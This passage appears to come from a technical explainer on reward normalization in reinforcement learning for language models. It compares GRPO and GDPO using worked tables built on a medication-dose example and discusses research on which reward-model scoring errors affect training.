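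Removing the division can also go badly wrong. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct use, from −3 to 3, and another for the right format, 0 or 1. After standard GRPO, 76.3% of its answers had the right format, but without the division none did. The larger reward may have outweighed the smaller one.

GDPO addresses this by rescaling each reward separately within the group, adding the results, and then rescaling the total across the whole batch. This distinguishes some combinations of rewards that a plain sum would treat as the same. GDPO raised correct formatting to 80.7% and tool-use accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

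But rescaling each reward separately can erase stakes within a single group. Suppose one answer of four has a dangerous dose, another has a spelling mistake, and the other two are good:

| Answer | Dose reward | Spelling reward | GRPO, after adding the rewards | GDPO, before the batch step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous dose | −100 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.15 |
| Spelling mistake | 0 | −1 | 0.56 | −1.15 |
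| Good | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| Good | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.15 |

GRPO barely penalizes the spelling mistake, and GDPO penalizes it as heavily as the overdose. The GDPO paper allows the rescaled rewards to be weighted, so a trainer could multiply the dose column by 10. The dose would then matter most again, but doses of 300 mg and 1,500 mg would still get the same penalty if each was the only bad answer to its own prompt.

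When rewards really are in a common unit, it seems better to subtract each group's average and divide by one spread for the whole batch. The dose error in the first example would then keep an advantage 100 times as large as the spelling error's. Ge and colleagues found that their smaller model learned less well with this kind of shared scaling, so it may make learning worse. A trainer could instead keep GRPO's division and multiply each prompt's advantages by a modest weight based on the prompt's stakes.

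### Which scoring errors do harm

The effect of a wrong score also depends on which answers the policy is likely to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this in a simplified model with one prompt and exact updates. When the answers have no features in common, the push on answer $y$ is

$$\text{push}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's current probability of writing the answer, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A mistaken score therefore has little effect if the policy almost never writes that answer. It also does little harm if the score is below average, unless the answer is actually the best one, because training won't make the answer more common.

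Suppose the policy gives a complete answer 1% of the time, omits the daily limit, as answer C does, 60% of the time, and gives a wrong dose 39% of the time. The trainer can score C at 0.8, roughly what it deserves, or at −1, as if it were as bad as a wrong dose.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push | Reward if C scores −1 | Push if C scores −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 1% | 1 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.020 |
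| Omits the limit | 60% | 0.8 | 0.420 | −1 | −0.012 |
| Wrong dose | 39% | −1 | −0.429 | −1 | −0.008 |

With the fair score, nearly all the reinforcement goes to answer C because the policy already writes it so often. As C takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, leaving the complete answer with a small advantage and a tiny probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay stuck near such a mediocre answer arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. With the unfairly low score, which they give as an example of a beneficial error, training reinforces only the complete answer.

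Something similar happened in real training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model received prompts with two extra instructions each. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and a stricter one gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, the model trained with partial credit sometimes learned to follow only that one, while the model trained with the stricter reward could learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

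The stricter reward is dangerous for medical answers because if the policy never samples a complete answer, A and C get the same score, all the advantages are zero, and nothing discourages the overdose. Even in the table, scoring C at −1 cuts the push against wrong doses from 0.429 to 0.008. It would be safer to give partial credit until wrong doses are rare and complete answers start to appear, and then become stricter about the missing limit.

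The same reasoning applies to testing reward models. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues tried a version that ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, ArmoRM. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. It still makes sense to test a reward model on answers from the policy it will train. If that policy often writes 300 mg and almost never 1,500 mg, a mistake about 300 mg matters more for the next update than one about 1,500 mg.

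A mistake about a rare answer doesn't stay harmless forever, since the proof requires the answer's starting probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also enlarge a small scoring error whenever the rare answer turns up. If one answer in a group of eight gives 1,500 mg and the reward model scores it 0.1 above the other seven, which all have the same score, its advantage is about 2.6, the same as if the gap had been 100.
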